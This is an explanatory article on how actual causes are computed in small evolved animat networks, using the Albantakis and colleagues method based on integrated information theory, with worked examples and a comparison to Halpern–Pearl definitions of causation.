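# What caused an animat's action: actual causation and intrinsic autonomy in evolved artificial agents

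## Evolved animats and the question of what caused an action

An animat is a small simulated agent with a few sensors, a few motors and a neural network between them. The network evolves in simulation rather than being designed. Over thousands of generations, the agents that do best at some task leave the most copies. Researchers in neuroscience and artificial life use animats as model organisms because their networks are small enough for a computer to work through every possible state, yet the animats can still do things like navigate a maze or catch a falling object. That makes them convenient for studying what caused an agent's action, which is hard to determine for a brain or a large AI system.

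For example, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within?*, followed one animat through a trial in which a block falls from the top of a small grid while the animat moves left or right along the bottom. The animat moved right at time step 15 and again at time step 32, with its two motors in the same states both times. One of its two sensors, S1, connects directly to both motors and was off just before each move. By their causal analysis, the other sensor and three internal nodes together caused the move at step 15, and S1's being off played no part. At step 32, S1's being off was part of the cause.

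So the action, the wiring and the reading of S1 were the same, but the causes differed because the rest of the network was in a different state. Neither a film of the animat's behaviour nor its wiring diagram would have revealed this. Understanding what does reveal it requires knowing how such a network works.

### The Markov Brain

The animat's network is a Markov Brain. *Markov Brains* (Hintze, Edlund and colleagues, 2017) describes the design in detail. In the block-catching animats, every node is binary, either on (1) or off (0), and there are at most eight: two sensors (S1 and S2), two motors (M1 and M2) and four hidden nodes (A to D), which are neither sensors nor motors. At each time step, the simulation writes the sensor readings into the sensor nodes. The other nodes then update all at once, based on the current states of the nodes that feed into them. Finally, the simulation reads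 the motors. The animat moves left if only M1 is on, moves right if only M2 is on, and otherwise stands still. The simulation resets the motors to off before the next update, so the hidden nodes receive no signal about what the animat has just done.

Each node in a Markov Brain can have its own inputs and its own logic function, whereas the nodes in a conventional artificial neural network come in layers and typically all apply the same function. A Markov Brain node's function may be a familiar one such as AND, or an unnamed table of ones and zeros. A genome encodes both the inputs and the functions. *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues, 2014) used a genome of between 1,000 and 20,000 whole numbers, each from 0 to 255. A gene begins wherever a 42 is directly followed by a 213. The next two numbers set how many inputs and outputs the gene's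 logic gate has, the eight after that set which nodes it connects, and the numbers that follow fill in its logic table. Changing one number can therefore rewire the network or alter what a node computes.

Evolution in that study started from 100 animats with no connections. Each animat went through 128 trials, and each success multiplied its score by 1.02. The program then drew the next 100 animats with probabilities proportional to their scores, so ten extra successes made an animat about 22 per cent more likely to reproduce. Each number in the genome then had a 0.5 per cent chance of changing at random. There was also a 2 per cent chance that a stretch of the genome was deleted and a 5 per cent chance that one was copied to another place in it. The study ran for 60,000 generations, while Juel and colleagues ran theirs for 30,000.

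Separate evolutionary runs produce different networks. Some are feed-forward, meaning that influence passes from sensors towards motors and no path leads from one node through another and back. Others are recurrent, with loops between hidden nodes. A node that feeds only into itself does not make a network recurrent in this sense. An animat's performance does not show which kind of network it has. In *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021), animats evolved to follow a winding path, and those that completed it included both kinds in every version of the task.

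### Why catching a block takes memory

The block world is a grid 16 columns wide and about 36 rows high. Its left and right edges join, so a block that leaves one side comes back on the other. At each time step, a block falls one row and drifts one column, always in the same direction. The animat is three columns wide, with a sensor at each end and a one-column blind gap between them. A sensor switches on when any part of the block is directly above it, at any height. The animat catches a block if the two overlap when the block reaches the bottom. The task is to catch blocks of some sizes and avoid the others, and Juel and colleagues varied its difficulty by changing the block sizes and the number of working sensors.

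The sensors detect neither a block's height nor its direction. If the animat stands still while a block one column wide drifts over it from left to right, the left sensor comes on, then neither, then the right one. A block drifting the other way produces the same three readings in reverse. The reading "left on, right off" occurs in both cases, so an animat that relies on that reading alone cannot always move the right way. It also needs information about earlier readings, which it can store only in its hidden nodes. According to Albantakis and colleagues, inferring direction takes at least two time steps of sensor input. Judging size can also require memory. Only a block at least three columns wide can switch on both sensors at once, so the animat can tell a one-column block from a two-column block only by the sequence of readings.

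A Markov Brain can retain information even though its next state depends only on its present one, because a node that feeds into itself can hold its state from step to step. Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011), in *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats*, evolved animats in a maze where a signal in each doorway indicates whether the next door lies to the right. The signal vanishes as soon as the animat leaves the doorway. In the fittest animat, one hidden node with a connection to itself kept the signal until the animat reached the next wall, where the node's state determined which way the animat turned.

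### Transition tables and interventions

Since every node follows a known rule, one can write down everything the network could do. The usual form is a transition probability matrix (TPM), a table with a row for each present state, a column for each possible next state, and in each cell the probability of going from the one to the other. Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017), in *What caused what?*, begin with a network of just two nodes, each of which receives input from both. One is an OR gate, which comes on if at least one of the two nodes was on. The other is an AND gate, which comes on only if both were. With the state of OR written first, the table is:

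| Present state (OR, AND) | Next: 00 | Next: 01 | Next: 10 | Next: 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every entry is 0 or 1 because this network is deterministic, as the block-catching animats are. Probabilistic gates would give values between 0 and 1. Eight binary nodes have 256 joint states, so their table has 65,536 cells. *IIT 3.0 Paper (2014)*, a worked example in the documentation for PyPhi, the software for these analyses, therefore uses a shorter form with one column per node, giving the probability that the node will be on. For eight nodes, this form has 2,048 cells and loses no information, because each node updates independently of the others given the present state.

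To fill in such a table, an experimenter puts the network into each of its states in turn and records what comes next. This is an intervention, because the experimenter sets the nodes from outside. In the table above, the column for 01 contains only zeros, so the two-node network never enters that state by itself. Someone who watched it run without intervening might never learn what belongs in the second row.

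Watching can also give a wrong idea of which node does what. Take two recorded runs of the same network, one that started with both nodes off and one that started with both on. It stays where it started in each. In these records OR is on whenever AND was on a step earlier and off whenever AND was off, so it looks as if AND controlled OR completely. Now switch AND off by hand in half of the cases where OR is on. The third row of the table gives the result: OR stays on. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. Write $p(B \mid A)$ for the probability of $B$ after observing $A$, and $p(B \mid do(A))$ for its probability after someone has brought $A$ about. With OR on as often as off at the outset,

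$$p(\text{OR on next} \mid \text{AND off}) = 0, \qquad p(\text{OR on next} \mid do(\text{AND off})) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The same gap exists for a working animat. During its task it passes through only some of its possible states, and which ones depends on the blocks or paths it meets. Albantakis points out that statistics from its recorded activity therefore partly describe the environment. A table built from interventions instead describes the network's own mechanisms.

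### General and actual causation

A complete TPM describes what would follow from every state, so it bears on general causation, which concerns whether events of one type bring about events of another type. It does not by itself answer the question about the two moves to the right. That question is about actual causation, or what caused what in a particular sequence of events.

*What Caused What?* (Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues, 2019), the published version of the 2017 preprint, uses AlphaGo, the neural network that beat human champions at the board game Go, as its illustration. The preprint's example of a general question is whether a certain kind of formation by an opponent typically leads AlphaGo to invade it. A more specific question is which part of the pattern on the board led AlphaGo to make one particular move. Engineers can't answer this just by recording every parameter and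 intermediate state of the network, because the record doesn't show which parts of what happened mattered.

The two-node network illustrates the difference. Suppose it is in state 10 and, as the table requires, stays there. OR is on at the second step because it was on at the first. AND also feeds into OR and can affect it, since switching AND on in state 00 would turn OR on at the next step. But in this transition AND was off, and an input that is off cannot turn an OR gate on. Similarly, S1 in the animat is connected to both motors but played no part in what they did at step 15. Nodes that are off can also be causes. AND is off at the second step because it was off at the first, when OR was already on and one more active input would have switched AND on. S1's being off at step 31 likewise contributed to the move at step 32.

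A cause may also consist of several nodes jointly, so Albantakis and colleagues use the occurrence as their unit, meaning a set of nodes in a particular state at a particular time. They would count the motor M1 being off at step 15 as one occurrence and the joint state of M1 and M2 as another, which may have its own cause. They also measure the strength of each causal link in bits, using a formula that compares the whole link with the same link cut into parts. There is no generally accepted definition of actual causation, and the finding that S1 contributed at one step and not at the other depends on the definition they chose.

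### Integrated information theory and Φ

The definition comes from integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness. Tononi and Koch, in *Consciousness* (2015), identify consciousness with integrated information, but one can use the mathematics without accepting that claim. It applies to any small network with a known TPM. The calculation starts from the network's present state and measures how far that state narrows down the states the network could have been in one step earlier and could be in one step later. These are constraints that the network exerts on itself. One then cuts the network into parts by replacing the connections between them with noise, and measures how much of the constraint disappears. The summary number Φ ("big phi") is the loss under the least damaging cut. A high Φ means that any division of the network would lose much of what it does as a whole.

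A feed-forward network has a Φ of zero however well it performs, because the theory requires the parts of a system to influence each other. For the same reason, any set of nodes that includes a sensor or a motor has a Φ of zero, so in these animats only sets of hidden nodes can have a Φ above zero. Φ describes a system in a state and does not identify what caused an action, since an action consists of motor states and the motors lie outside the system that Φ measures. An animat with a Φ of zero can still act, and its actions still have causes. In the easiest block task of the 2014 study, thirteen of fifty lineages reached a perfect score, and seven of those thirteen ended with a Φ of zero.

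Research on animats began with integrated information (Φ). Edlund and colleagues evolved animats in a maze 64 separate times and found that the fitter animats had more integrated information, by an early measure computed from recorded activity. In 2014, Albantakis and colleagues used a later version, computed from interventions, and found that Φ evolved to higher values in block tasks that required more memory. Its average rank correlation with fitness, however, was only 0.11 in the easiest task and 0.50 in the hardest. The causal analysis of single actions followed in 2019. The definition of an actual cause was published in May, and in August Juel and colleagues presented its application to animats at a conference on artificial life. They expected hidden nodes to contribute more to the causes of actions in animats whose tasks were harder relative to their sensors.

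That expectation raises the questions of what caused the action and whether the cause lay inside the animat. Answering the first does not settle the second. For example, when the doorway animat turns at a wall, the hidden node that holds the doorway signal helps cause the turn. That node is inside the network, but it is in its present state because of what a sensor registered some steps earlier. Whether the turn came from within depends on how far back one traces the causes and where one draws the boundary between the animat and its surroundings.

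## How the cause of an event in a small network is computed

Albantakis and colleagues compute what caused an event from a network's TPM and two successive states, one before the event and one after it. Their method returns a list of causal links, which they call the causal account of the transition. Each link connects an occurrence in the earlier state with an occurrence in the later one and has a strength in bits. For example, when the two-node network of OR and AND stays in state 10, the account has five links, few enough to calculate by hand.

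The method covers a single update of the network. One could apply it to two states several steps apart by using the probability of getting from the first to the second, but the result would ignore the states the network passed through in between. Albantakis and colleagues assume that the TPM is complete and correct, including the rows for states that the network never enters by itself, and deliberately set aside the problem of an incomplete or mistaken model. They also assume that nodes influence each other only from one step to the next, never within a step.

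The analyst must also choose which nodes to treat as background. A background node stays in its actual state, while the calculation covers all possible states of the other nodes. Treating a node as background can therefore change the strength of the links.

### Realization and composition

Albantakis and colleagues adapt five principles of IIT into requirements for causation: realization, composition, information, integration and exclusion. Realization requires the transition to be possible, meaning the TPM gives the later state a probability above zero after the earlier one. Only parts of these two states can be causes or effects.

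Composition means that every set of nodes is a candidate cause, as well as every single node. For example, suppose that both inputs to an XNOR gate, which comes on when its two inputs match, were on. If one input is unknown, the gate comes on half the time whether the other is on or off. A method that considered only single nodes would therefore find no cause, even though the two inputs together do affect the probability that the gate comes on.

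### Information: how far an event narrows down the past

The information requirement is that an occurrence must raise the probability of its cause. The calculation works from effect to cause because the search starts from the later event and measures how far that event narrows down what the earlier state could have been.

Write $y$ for the later occurrence, $X$ for the nodes in a candidate cause and $x$ for the state that those nodes were actually in. The cause repertoire is a probability distribution over all the states that $X$ could have been in, given $y$. If $y$ is the state of a single node, the repertoire gives $x$ the probability

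$$\pi(x \mid y) = \frac{\sum_{w} p(y \mid do(x, w))}{\sum_{z} p(y \mid do(z))}.$$

Here $w$ runs through every state of the earlier nodes left out of $X$, and $z$ runs through every state of all the earlier nodes. In a deterministic network, this can be computed by listing the earlier states that lead to $y$ and finding the fraction in which $X$ is in state $x$.

If one knows nothing about $y$, every state of $X$ is equally probable. For $k$ binary nodes, the unconstrained probability $\pi(x)$ is therefore $1/2^k$. The cause information compares the two probabilities:

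$$\rho(x, y) = \log_2 \frac{\pi(x \mid y)}{\pi(x)}.$$

One bit means that $y$ doubles the probability of $x$. If $\rho$ is zero or negative, $x$ cannot be a cause of $y$.

An AND gate with inputs A and B gives the simplest case. Suppose both inputs were on and the gate came on. Only one of the four input states, 11, turns the gate on, so the gate's being on raises the probability of that state from 0.25 to 1:

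$$\rho = \log_2 \frac{1}{0.25} = 2 \text{ bits}.$$

For A alone, the probability of being on rises from 0.5 to 1, which is 1 bit. B alone also gives 1 bit.

When the two-node network stays in state 10, OR is on and AND is off. OR is on after three of the four possible earlier states (01, 10 and 11). It was already on in two of those three, so given that OR is on now, the probability that it was on before rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and $\rho$ is $\log_2(4/3)$, or 0.415 bits. AND was off in only one of the three, so the probability that it was off falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and $\rho$ is −0.585 bits. Because this value is negative, AND being off did not cause OR to stay on.

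This count gives every earlier state the same weight, including 01, which is one of the three states that turn OR on but which the network never enters by itself. If 01 were left out and the remaining states (00, 10 and 11) were weighted equally, knowing that OR is on would raise the probability that it was on before from 2/3 to 1, and the link would have 0.585 bits instead of 0.415.

Albantakis and colleagues keep the equal weights because they think the same mechanism going through the same transition should always get the same causal account, whatever larger system it belongs to and however rare the transition is. If input A to an OR gate is on far more often than input B, this does not change how either input affects the gate when that input is on. They accept that observed frequencies make sense in a measure of average causal influence over a long period, but regard them as irrelevant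 to a single transition.

The same method applies to gates with some randomness. If a gate copies its one input perfectly, the causal link between them is 1 bit when both are on. For a slightly noisy copying gate, Albantakis and colleagues obtain 0.848 bits, which is the value if the gate copies correctly nine times in ten. In the rare case that the input is on but this gate stays off, the input's state lowers the probability of that outcome, so there is no causal link. They suggest that the cause may then lie in something missing from the model, or that the event may be due to physical noise.

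### Integration: cutting the link into parts

A later occurrence can consist of several nodes. It then has a cause of its own only if the nodes together constrain the past more than they do separately. To check this integration requirement, one first combines the repertoires of the individual nodes $y_i$ by multiplying them and rescaling the result so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi(x \mid y) = \frac{\prod_i \pi(x \mid y_i)}{\sum_{x'} \prod_i \pi(x' \mid y_i)}.$$

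Multiplying the separate repertoires avoids an error that could arise from using the joint probabilities in the TPM directly. The states of two later nodes may be correlated only because the nodes share an input outside $X$, and such a correlation should not count as a constraint on $X$.

One then cuts the link. A partition $\psi$ divides $y$ into two or more parts and gives each part some of the nodes in $X$, or none. No node in $X$ can go to more than one part. After the cut, each part of $y$ constrains only its own share of $X$. Any nodes that went to no part, with joint state $x_0$, return to their unconstrained probability. The probability of $x$ under the partition is the product

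$$\pi(x \mid y)_\psi = \pi(x_0) \prod_j \pi(x_j \mid y_j).$$

Some partitions do more damage than others. The causal strength α is the loss under the least damaging one:

$$\alpha(x, y) = \min_{\psi} \; \log_2 \frac{\pi(x \mid y)}{\pi(x \mid y)_\psi}.$$

Using the least damaging partition keeps the measure from counting anything that the separate parts already account for. If $y$ is a single node, the only permitted cut separates it from $X$ completely, so α equals $\rho$. The link between the AND gate and its two inputs therefore has an α of 2 bits.

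The cut matters for the joint state of the OR and AND pair. OR is on after 01, 10 and 11, while AND is off after 00, 01 and 10. Only 01 and 10 produce both outputs, and the combined repertoire gives each a probability of 0.5. The probability of the actual earlier state, 10, rises from 0.25 to 0.5, so $\rho$ is 1 bit.

There are nine ways to cut this link. The least damaging one leaves OR connected to its own earlier state and AND to its own. OR's being on gives a probability of 2/3 that OR was on before, and AND's being off gives a probability of 2/3 that AND was off before. The product is 4/9, or 0.444, and therefore

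$$\alpha = \log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.444} = 0.17 \text{ bits}.$$

The two separate links account for 0.83 of the original 1 bit, and the remaining 0.17 belongs to the joint state alone because the OR and AND gates share their inputs. Albantakis and colleagues compare this pair with an OR gate and an AND gate that have separate inputs. The single-node links are the same there, but the joint state has no cause of its own. Its probability is 4/9 both before and after the cut, so α is zero.

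### Exclusion: one cause for each occurrence

Several candidates can have a positive α for the same occurrence. Under the exclusion requirement, an occurrence has only one actual cause, the candidate with the highest α. For the AND gate, that is the joint state of both inputs, which has an α of 2 bits, compared with 1 bit for either input alone. Albantakis and colleagues argue that once sets of nodes count as candidates, it would be illogical to name A, B and the pair AB all as the cause. The nodes that make up the actual cause are called the cause purview.

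A candidate may also have the same maximal α as a smaller set inside it, in which case a minimality condition rules out the larger candidate. For example, when OR stays on in state 10, the earlier joint state 10 has an α of 0.415 bits, the same as OR's earlier state alone, because AND adds nothing. The cause is therefore OR's earlier state alone.

A majority gate illustrates both rules. The gate, M, has four inputs, A to D, and turns on if at least three of them are on. In this example, the inputs were in state 1110 and M turned on. Five of the sixteen input states turn M on: 1110, 1101, 1011, 0111 and 1111. The strength of each candidate cause can be calculated by counting how many of these five states contain it.

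| Candidate cause | "On" states that contain it | Probability given M on | Unconstrained probability | α or ρ in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = 0 | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −1.32 |
| A = 1 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| AB = 11 | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.26 |
| ABC = 111 | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | 0.125 | 1.68 |
| ABCD = 1110 | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | 0.0625 | 1.68 |

B and C each have the same value as A, and AC and BC have the same value as AB. Sets that combine D with only one or two of the other inputs reach at most 0.68 bits. The three active inputs together tie with the full input state at $\log_2(0.4/0.125) = 1.68$ bits, because M comes on whenever A, B and C are all on, whatever D does. The full input state is not minimal, so ABC = 111 is the actual cause.

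The method selects these three inputs because M's being on constrains them most. They are also just enough to turn the gate on, though the method does not test for that. Albantakis and colleagues prove that the two criteria give the same result for any gate of this type. If such a gate comes on when at least $k$ of its inputs are on, the actual cause of its coming on is a set of exactly $k$ active inputs.

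Now suppose the same gate has D fixed at 0 as a background condition. M can then turn on only if A, B and C are all on. The cause is still ABC = 111, but M being on now raises the probability of that state from 0.125 to 1, so the link has 3 bits instead of 1.68.

Minimality can resolve a tie between two candidates only if one contains the other. If neither does, as when more inputs are on than the gate needs, Albantakis and colleagues leave the actual cause undetermined between them. If no candidate has an α above zero, the occurrence has no cause within the network.

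### Effects need not mirror causes

The method looks for effects in a separate calculation, in the other direction. One sets an earlier occurrence, averages over the states of all the other earlier nodes, and measures how far this raises the probability of each later occurrence. The partitions, the choice of the highest α and the minimality condition then apply in the same way. For the two-node network, the complete result is:

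| Occurrence | Its actual cause one step earlier | Its actual effect one step later |
|---|---|---|
| OR on | OR on (0.415 bits) | OR on (0.415 bits) |
| AND off | AND off (0.415 bits) | AND off (0.415 bits) |
| OR on and AND off, jointly | OR on and AND off, jointly (0.17 bits) | none |

The last row lists a cause but no effect. Going forwards, OR being on is enough to keep it on, and AND being off is enough to keep it off, so splitting the joint link into these two parts loses nothing. Going backwards, neither node's later state is enough to determine the network's earlier state, so combining the two later states helps.

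The mismatch between causes and effects is larger in a small image classifier described by Albantakis and colleagues. It has three inputs, A, B and C, representing three pixels in a row, and three detectors. The dot detector comes on if exactly one pixel is on, the segment detector if the pixels are 110 or 011, and the line detector if all three are on. With the input 001, only the dot detector comes on. The cause of the segment detector being off is B being off, but the effect of B being off is the joint state of all three detectors, because it makes each detector's state more probable.

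The cause of the dot detector's coming on is the whole input 001, including the two dark pixels, because a lit pixel is a dot only if its neighbours are off. Pixel C is the only one that is on, but it does not count as a cause by itself. With A and B unknown, turning C on lowers the probability of exactly one active pixel from 3/8 to 1/4.

One can cut a whole transition as well as a single link. Albantakis and colleagues use $\mathcal{A}$ for how much strength a transition's causal account loses under the least damaging such cut. If $\mathcal{A}$ is zero, either the transition consists of separate transitions with no causal links between them, or it includes a node that played no causal part. For the OR and AND pair, the least damaging cut destroys only the joint link, and $\mathcal{A}$ is 0.17 bits.

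### The cost of checking every set

The arithmetic in these examples is easy, but the amount grows very fast. A network of $n$ nodes has $2^n - 1$ non-empty sets of nodes. Any of these sets may be an occurrence to explain, and any may be a candidate cause, so there are $(2^n - 1)^2$ pairs to examine. Each pair also has its own partitions. The table gives the number of pairs and the number of ways to partition the largest pair under the definition above.

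| Nodes | Pairs of occurrence and candidate cause | Ways to cut the largest pair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 225 | 2,728 |
| 8 | 65,025 | about 4.5 billion |

Searching for effects as well doubles the number of pairs. Albantakis and colleagues concede that an exhaustive analysis is feasible only in rather small systems. A network like AlphaGo is far too large for it. They hope exact results for small systems will help others develop approximations for larger ones.

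For some types of gate, such as the majority gate, general results make the search unnecessary. When a search is needed, it rarely has to find the causes of every possible set of nodes. In an animat with two sensors, four hidden nodes and two motors, finding only the cause of the joint motor state means considering 63 candidate causes, one for each non-empty subset of the six sensors and hidden nodes. Because there are only two motors to separate, these candidates together allow 4,095 cuts, which takes a computer very little time.

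### PyPhi and later versions of the theory

The PyPhi software does the whole calculation for networks of binary nodes. The user supplies the network's TPM, its states before and after the transition, and the nodes of interest at each step. The *Actual Causation* example in PyPhi's documentation applies the calculation to the OR and AND pair and gives the five links above, with 0.1699 bits for the joint state.

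The results depend on which partitions the calculation uses. According to the same example, the correct setting is to try all of them, while a more restricted family, which the example itself uses, gives a reasonable approximation. The two-part cuts of IIT 3.0, the 2014 version of the theory, give wrong answers. Anyone comparing published α values should therefore check which partitions each calculation used.

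In July 2026, PyPhi's project page still listed actual causation among the software's functions and credited it to the 2019 paper. The default installation was a 1.x version, which implements IIT 3.0. Version 2.0, which implements IIT 4.0, was in development but already available to download.

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) changed several parts of the theory that the 2019 method had borrowed. It adopted a measure called the intrinsic difference from an earlier publication, updated the permitted partitions and changed how the theory resolves ties. These changes concern φ ("small phi"), the integrated information of a single set of nodes within a system. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) explains that computing φ involves searching among the states that could have been the cause or could be the effect, while computing α uses the states that actually occurred.

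By default, PyPhi now uses a form of the intrinsic difference for φ, but for actual causation it still uses pointwise mutual information, the plain logarithm of a ratio of probabilities that Albantakis and colleagues used in 2019.

Replacing one measure with the other could change which nodes count as the cause. The intrinsic difference multiplies the logarithm by the probability of the state. With this weighting, the majority gate's three active inputs would score $0.4 \times 1.68 = 0.67$, while two active inputs would score $0.6 \times 1.26 = 0.76$. Pairs would then rank above the full set of three, and the cause would be undetermined among AB, AC and BC, although no pair is enough to turn the gate on. Albantakis and colleagues considered such a weight in 2019 but left it out, reasoning that the transition already fixes which states occurred.

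A more recent refinement of φ would cause a different problem for deterministic networks such as the block-catching animats. According to *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026), the refined measure takes the smaller of two quantities, one of which is zero when the outcome is certain. The integrated information of a whole deterministic system can then be zero even if cutting it would change a great deal. The 2019 formula for α has no such term, and a deterministic AND gate with both inputs on still has a cause with an α of 2 bits.

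## How this definition of a cause differs from others

The best-known definitions of an actual cause start from the "but-for" test used in law, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The test works for an AND gate with both inputs on, because switching off either input switches off the gate. It fails when another possible cause would have produced the same effect. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives the example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered it, so Suzy's throw fails the test.

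In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2005) repair the test by applying it under altered circumstances. They describe a situation with variables and structural equations, each of which gives one variable's value from those of others. The logic tables of an animat's nodes are equations of this kind. If Billy does not throw, the shattering depends on Suzy's throw, so her throw can count as a cause. But the shattering also depends on Billy's throw if Suzy does not throw, and his throw should not count, so the difficulty is deciding which altered circumstances to allow.

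There are three versions of the definition, and they differ on this point alone. All three require that the cause and the effect both happened and that no smaller part of the cause would pass the test. In the original version, one may set other variables to values they did not have, subject to a check that the cause still produces the effect. An updated version makes the check stricter: the effect must also persist if some of the altered variables go back to their actual values. In Halpern's modified version, one may only hold other variables at the values they actually had. Then $X = x$ is a cause of an outcome $\varphi$ if there is an alternative value $x'$ and a set of other variables $W$, with actual values $w$, such that

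$$[X \leftarrow x', \; W \leftarrow w] \; \neg \varphi.$$

In words, changing $X$ to $x'$ while keeping $W$ at its actual value prevents the outcome. To apply this to the bottle, Halpern adds, for each rock, a variable for whether it hits. Billy's rock did not hit. Holding that fact fixed and removing Suzy's throw leaves the bottle whole, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle shatters without it whatever is held fixed.

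The IIT method cannot reproduce this result in a single update, because if the throws happen at one step and the bottle breaks at the next, the bottle is an OR gate with both inputs on. Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that cases where one cause pre-empts another have no direct equivalent in such simple models. The two approaches can be compared more directly when all the inputs act at once.

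### Enough to produce it or enough to prevent it

Suppose lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would be enough to burn it down. Under the original and updated definitions, the lightning and the match are each a cause of the fire. Under the modified definition, the cause is the two together, because preventing the fire would have required removing both. Under the IIT definition, the cause is one of them, with a strength of 0.415 bits, but which one is undetermined.

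The pattern reverses if the fire needs both the lightning and the match. Under all three Halpern–Pearl versions, the two are separate causes because removing either one prevents the fire, while under the IIT definition the pair is a single cause with 2 bits.

A short calculation explains the reversal. By Bayes' rule, the ratio inside the formula for cause information also works in the forward direction:

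$$\frac{\pi(x \mid y)}{\pi(x)} = \frac{p(y \mid do(x))}{p(y)}.$$

Here $p(y \mid do(x))$ is the probability of the later event $y$ after setting the candidate cause, averaged over all states of the other nodes, and $p(y)$ is its average probability over all earlier states. In a deterministic network, the complete earlier state makes $y$ certain, so the highest possible strength for a single node's state is $\log_2(1/p(y))$. Every set of nodes that guarantees $y$ reaches this maximum, and the minimality condition removes any set with unnecessary members. The IIT cause of a single node's state in a deterministic network is therefore always a minimal set that guarantees that state, whereas a cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition is a minimal set whose change would prevent it.

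The IIT and modified Halpern–Pearl definitions give causes of different sizes for the majority gate, which comes on when at least three of its four inputs are on. If $m$ inputs are on and the gate needs $k$, the IIT cause has $k$ members, while a modified Halpern–Pearl cause has $m - k + 1$, the smallest number of inputs that would have to be switched off to turn the gate off. The table shows the results for this gate and the other standard cases.

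| Case | Original definition | Modified definition | IIT definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire, either source enough | Lightning; match | Both jointly | One of the two, undetermined (0.415 bits) |
| Fire, both sources needed | Lightning; match | Lightning; match | Both jointly (2 bits) |
| Majority gate, inputs 1110 | A; B; C | A; B; C | A, B and C jointly (1.68 bits) |
| Majority gate, inputs 1111 | A; B; C; D | Any pair | Any three, undetermined (1.68 bits) |
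| Poison and antidote | Antidote | Antidote | Antidote (0.415 bits) |
| Antidote but no poison | Antidote; absence of poison | Both jointly | One of the two, undetermined (0.415 bits) |
| Loaded gun, (A and B) or C, inputs 101 | A; C | C | C (0.678 bits) |

In this calculation, the number of bits depends only on how many earlier states lead to the outcome. The majority gate gets 1.68 bits for both input states because five of its sixteen possible input states turn it on, regardless of how many inputs are actually on.

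### The antidote and the gun

In the poison story, an assassin poisons the king's tea, a bodyguard adds an antidote and the king survives. He would die only if there were poison and no antidote. The bodyguard's action passes the simple but-for test, and it counts as a cause under all the definitions.

Halpern discusses a variant in which the assassin adds no poison, but the bodyguard still adds the antidote. Most people would say that the antidote did not cause the survival. Under the original and updated definitions it is a cause, because it would have mattered if there had been poison. Under the modified definition it is still part of a cause. The IIT method treats this variant like the forest fire with two sources. The absence of poison and the presence of the antidote were each enough for survival, so the cause is undetermined between them and the antidote isn't ruled out.

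In the gun case, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots it, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C loads and shoots his. The original definition counts A's loading as a cause of the death because it allows us to imagine that B shot and C did not, in which case the death would depend on A's loading. This counterexample led to the updated definition, whose stricter check rules out A's loading because the prisoner would live if C did not shoot and B, as actually happened, did not shoot either.

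The IIT definition also gives C as the only cause, but it calculates effects separately. With B's choice left open, A's loading raises the probability of the death from 5/8 to 3/4, so the death is an actual effect of the loading. Albantakis and colleagues see this as a way to resolve the dispute, because A's action had an effect without being the cause. That resolution is odd for anyone who thinks A's loading did nothing to the prisoner in this case, where B did not fire.

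Halpern concedes that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and he judges his own by how useful it is on examples. Albantakis and colleagues object to revising a definition after each counterexample, because this gives little reason to trust the resulting definition on a neural network, where people have no intuitions to check it against. They start from general requirements instead, so their verdicts are only as convincing as those requirements and the choices that go with them.

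### At most one cause

The strangest result in the table comes from the rule that an occurrence has at most one cause. The model contains every relevant fact, yet the result is "either the lightning or the match, undetermined which", as if evidence were missing. Under the older definitions both are causes, which Halpern considers arguably an advantage of those definitions.

Albantakis and colleagues need the rule because they count sets of nodes as candidates, but they can also cite effects. The lightning and the match each have the fire as an actual effect, at 0.415 bits each, so a complete causal account includes both. This answer helps less with animats, because Juel and colleagues count only the causes of motor states and leave out the effects of sensor and hidden nodes.

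Tied candidate causes can be very different, as a voting example shows. Five people, A to E, vote on a proposal. If A and B agree, their vote decides. If A votes differently from all four others, A's vote decides. Otherwise the majority wins. A and B vote yes, the other three vote no, and the proposal passes. Halpern's intuition is that A's and B's votes are the causes. Under his modified definition, only A's vote is a cause by itself, unless the model includes variables for which rule was applied. Under the IIT definition, the cause is undetermined between two sets, each with 1 bit. One set is A and B. The other is A, C, D and E, which includes the three no voters because their votes meant that A's vote would still have decided if B had also voted no.

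### Equal weight for every state

The Halpern–Pearl definitions require the effect to depend on the cause in at least one permitted circumstance, while the IIT method averages over all of them. For example, an XOR gate comes on when its two inputs differ. If one input is held at its actual value, the other determines whether the gate comes on, so each input is a separate cause under the Halpern–Pearl definitions. The IIT method averages over both values of the first input, so the other makes no difference by itself, and the cause is the pair. Albantakis and colleagues prefer the IIT result because the gate responds to a difference between its inputs.

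Averaging also avoids a problem with searching for a single favourable circumstance. Suppose that five of seven voters choose candidate 1, two choose candidate 2 and nobody chooses candidate 3. Under the original and updated definitions, the votes for candidate 2 help cause candidate 1's victory, because in a closer election they could let candidate 1 win by splitting the opposing vote between candidates 2 and 3. But on average, a vote for candidate 2 makes candidate 1's victory less likely. The IIT cause is a set of four of the five votes for candidate 1.

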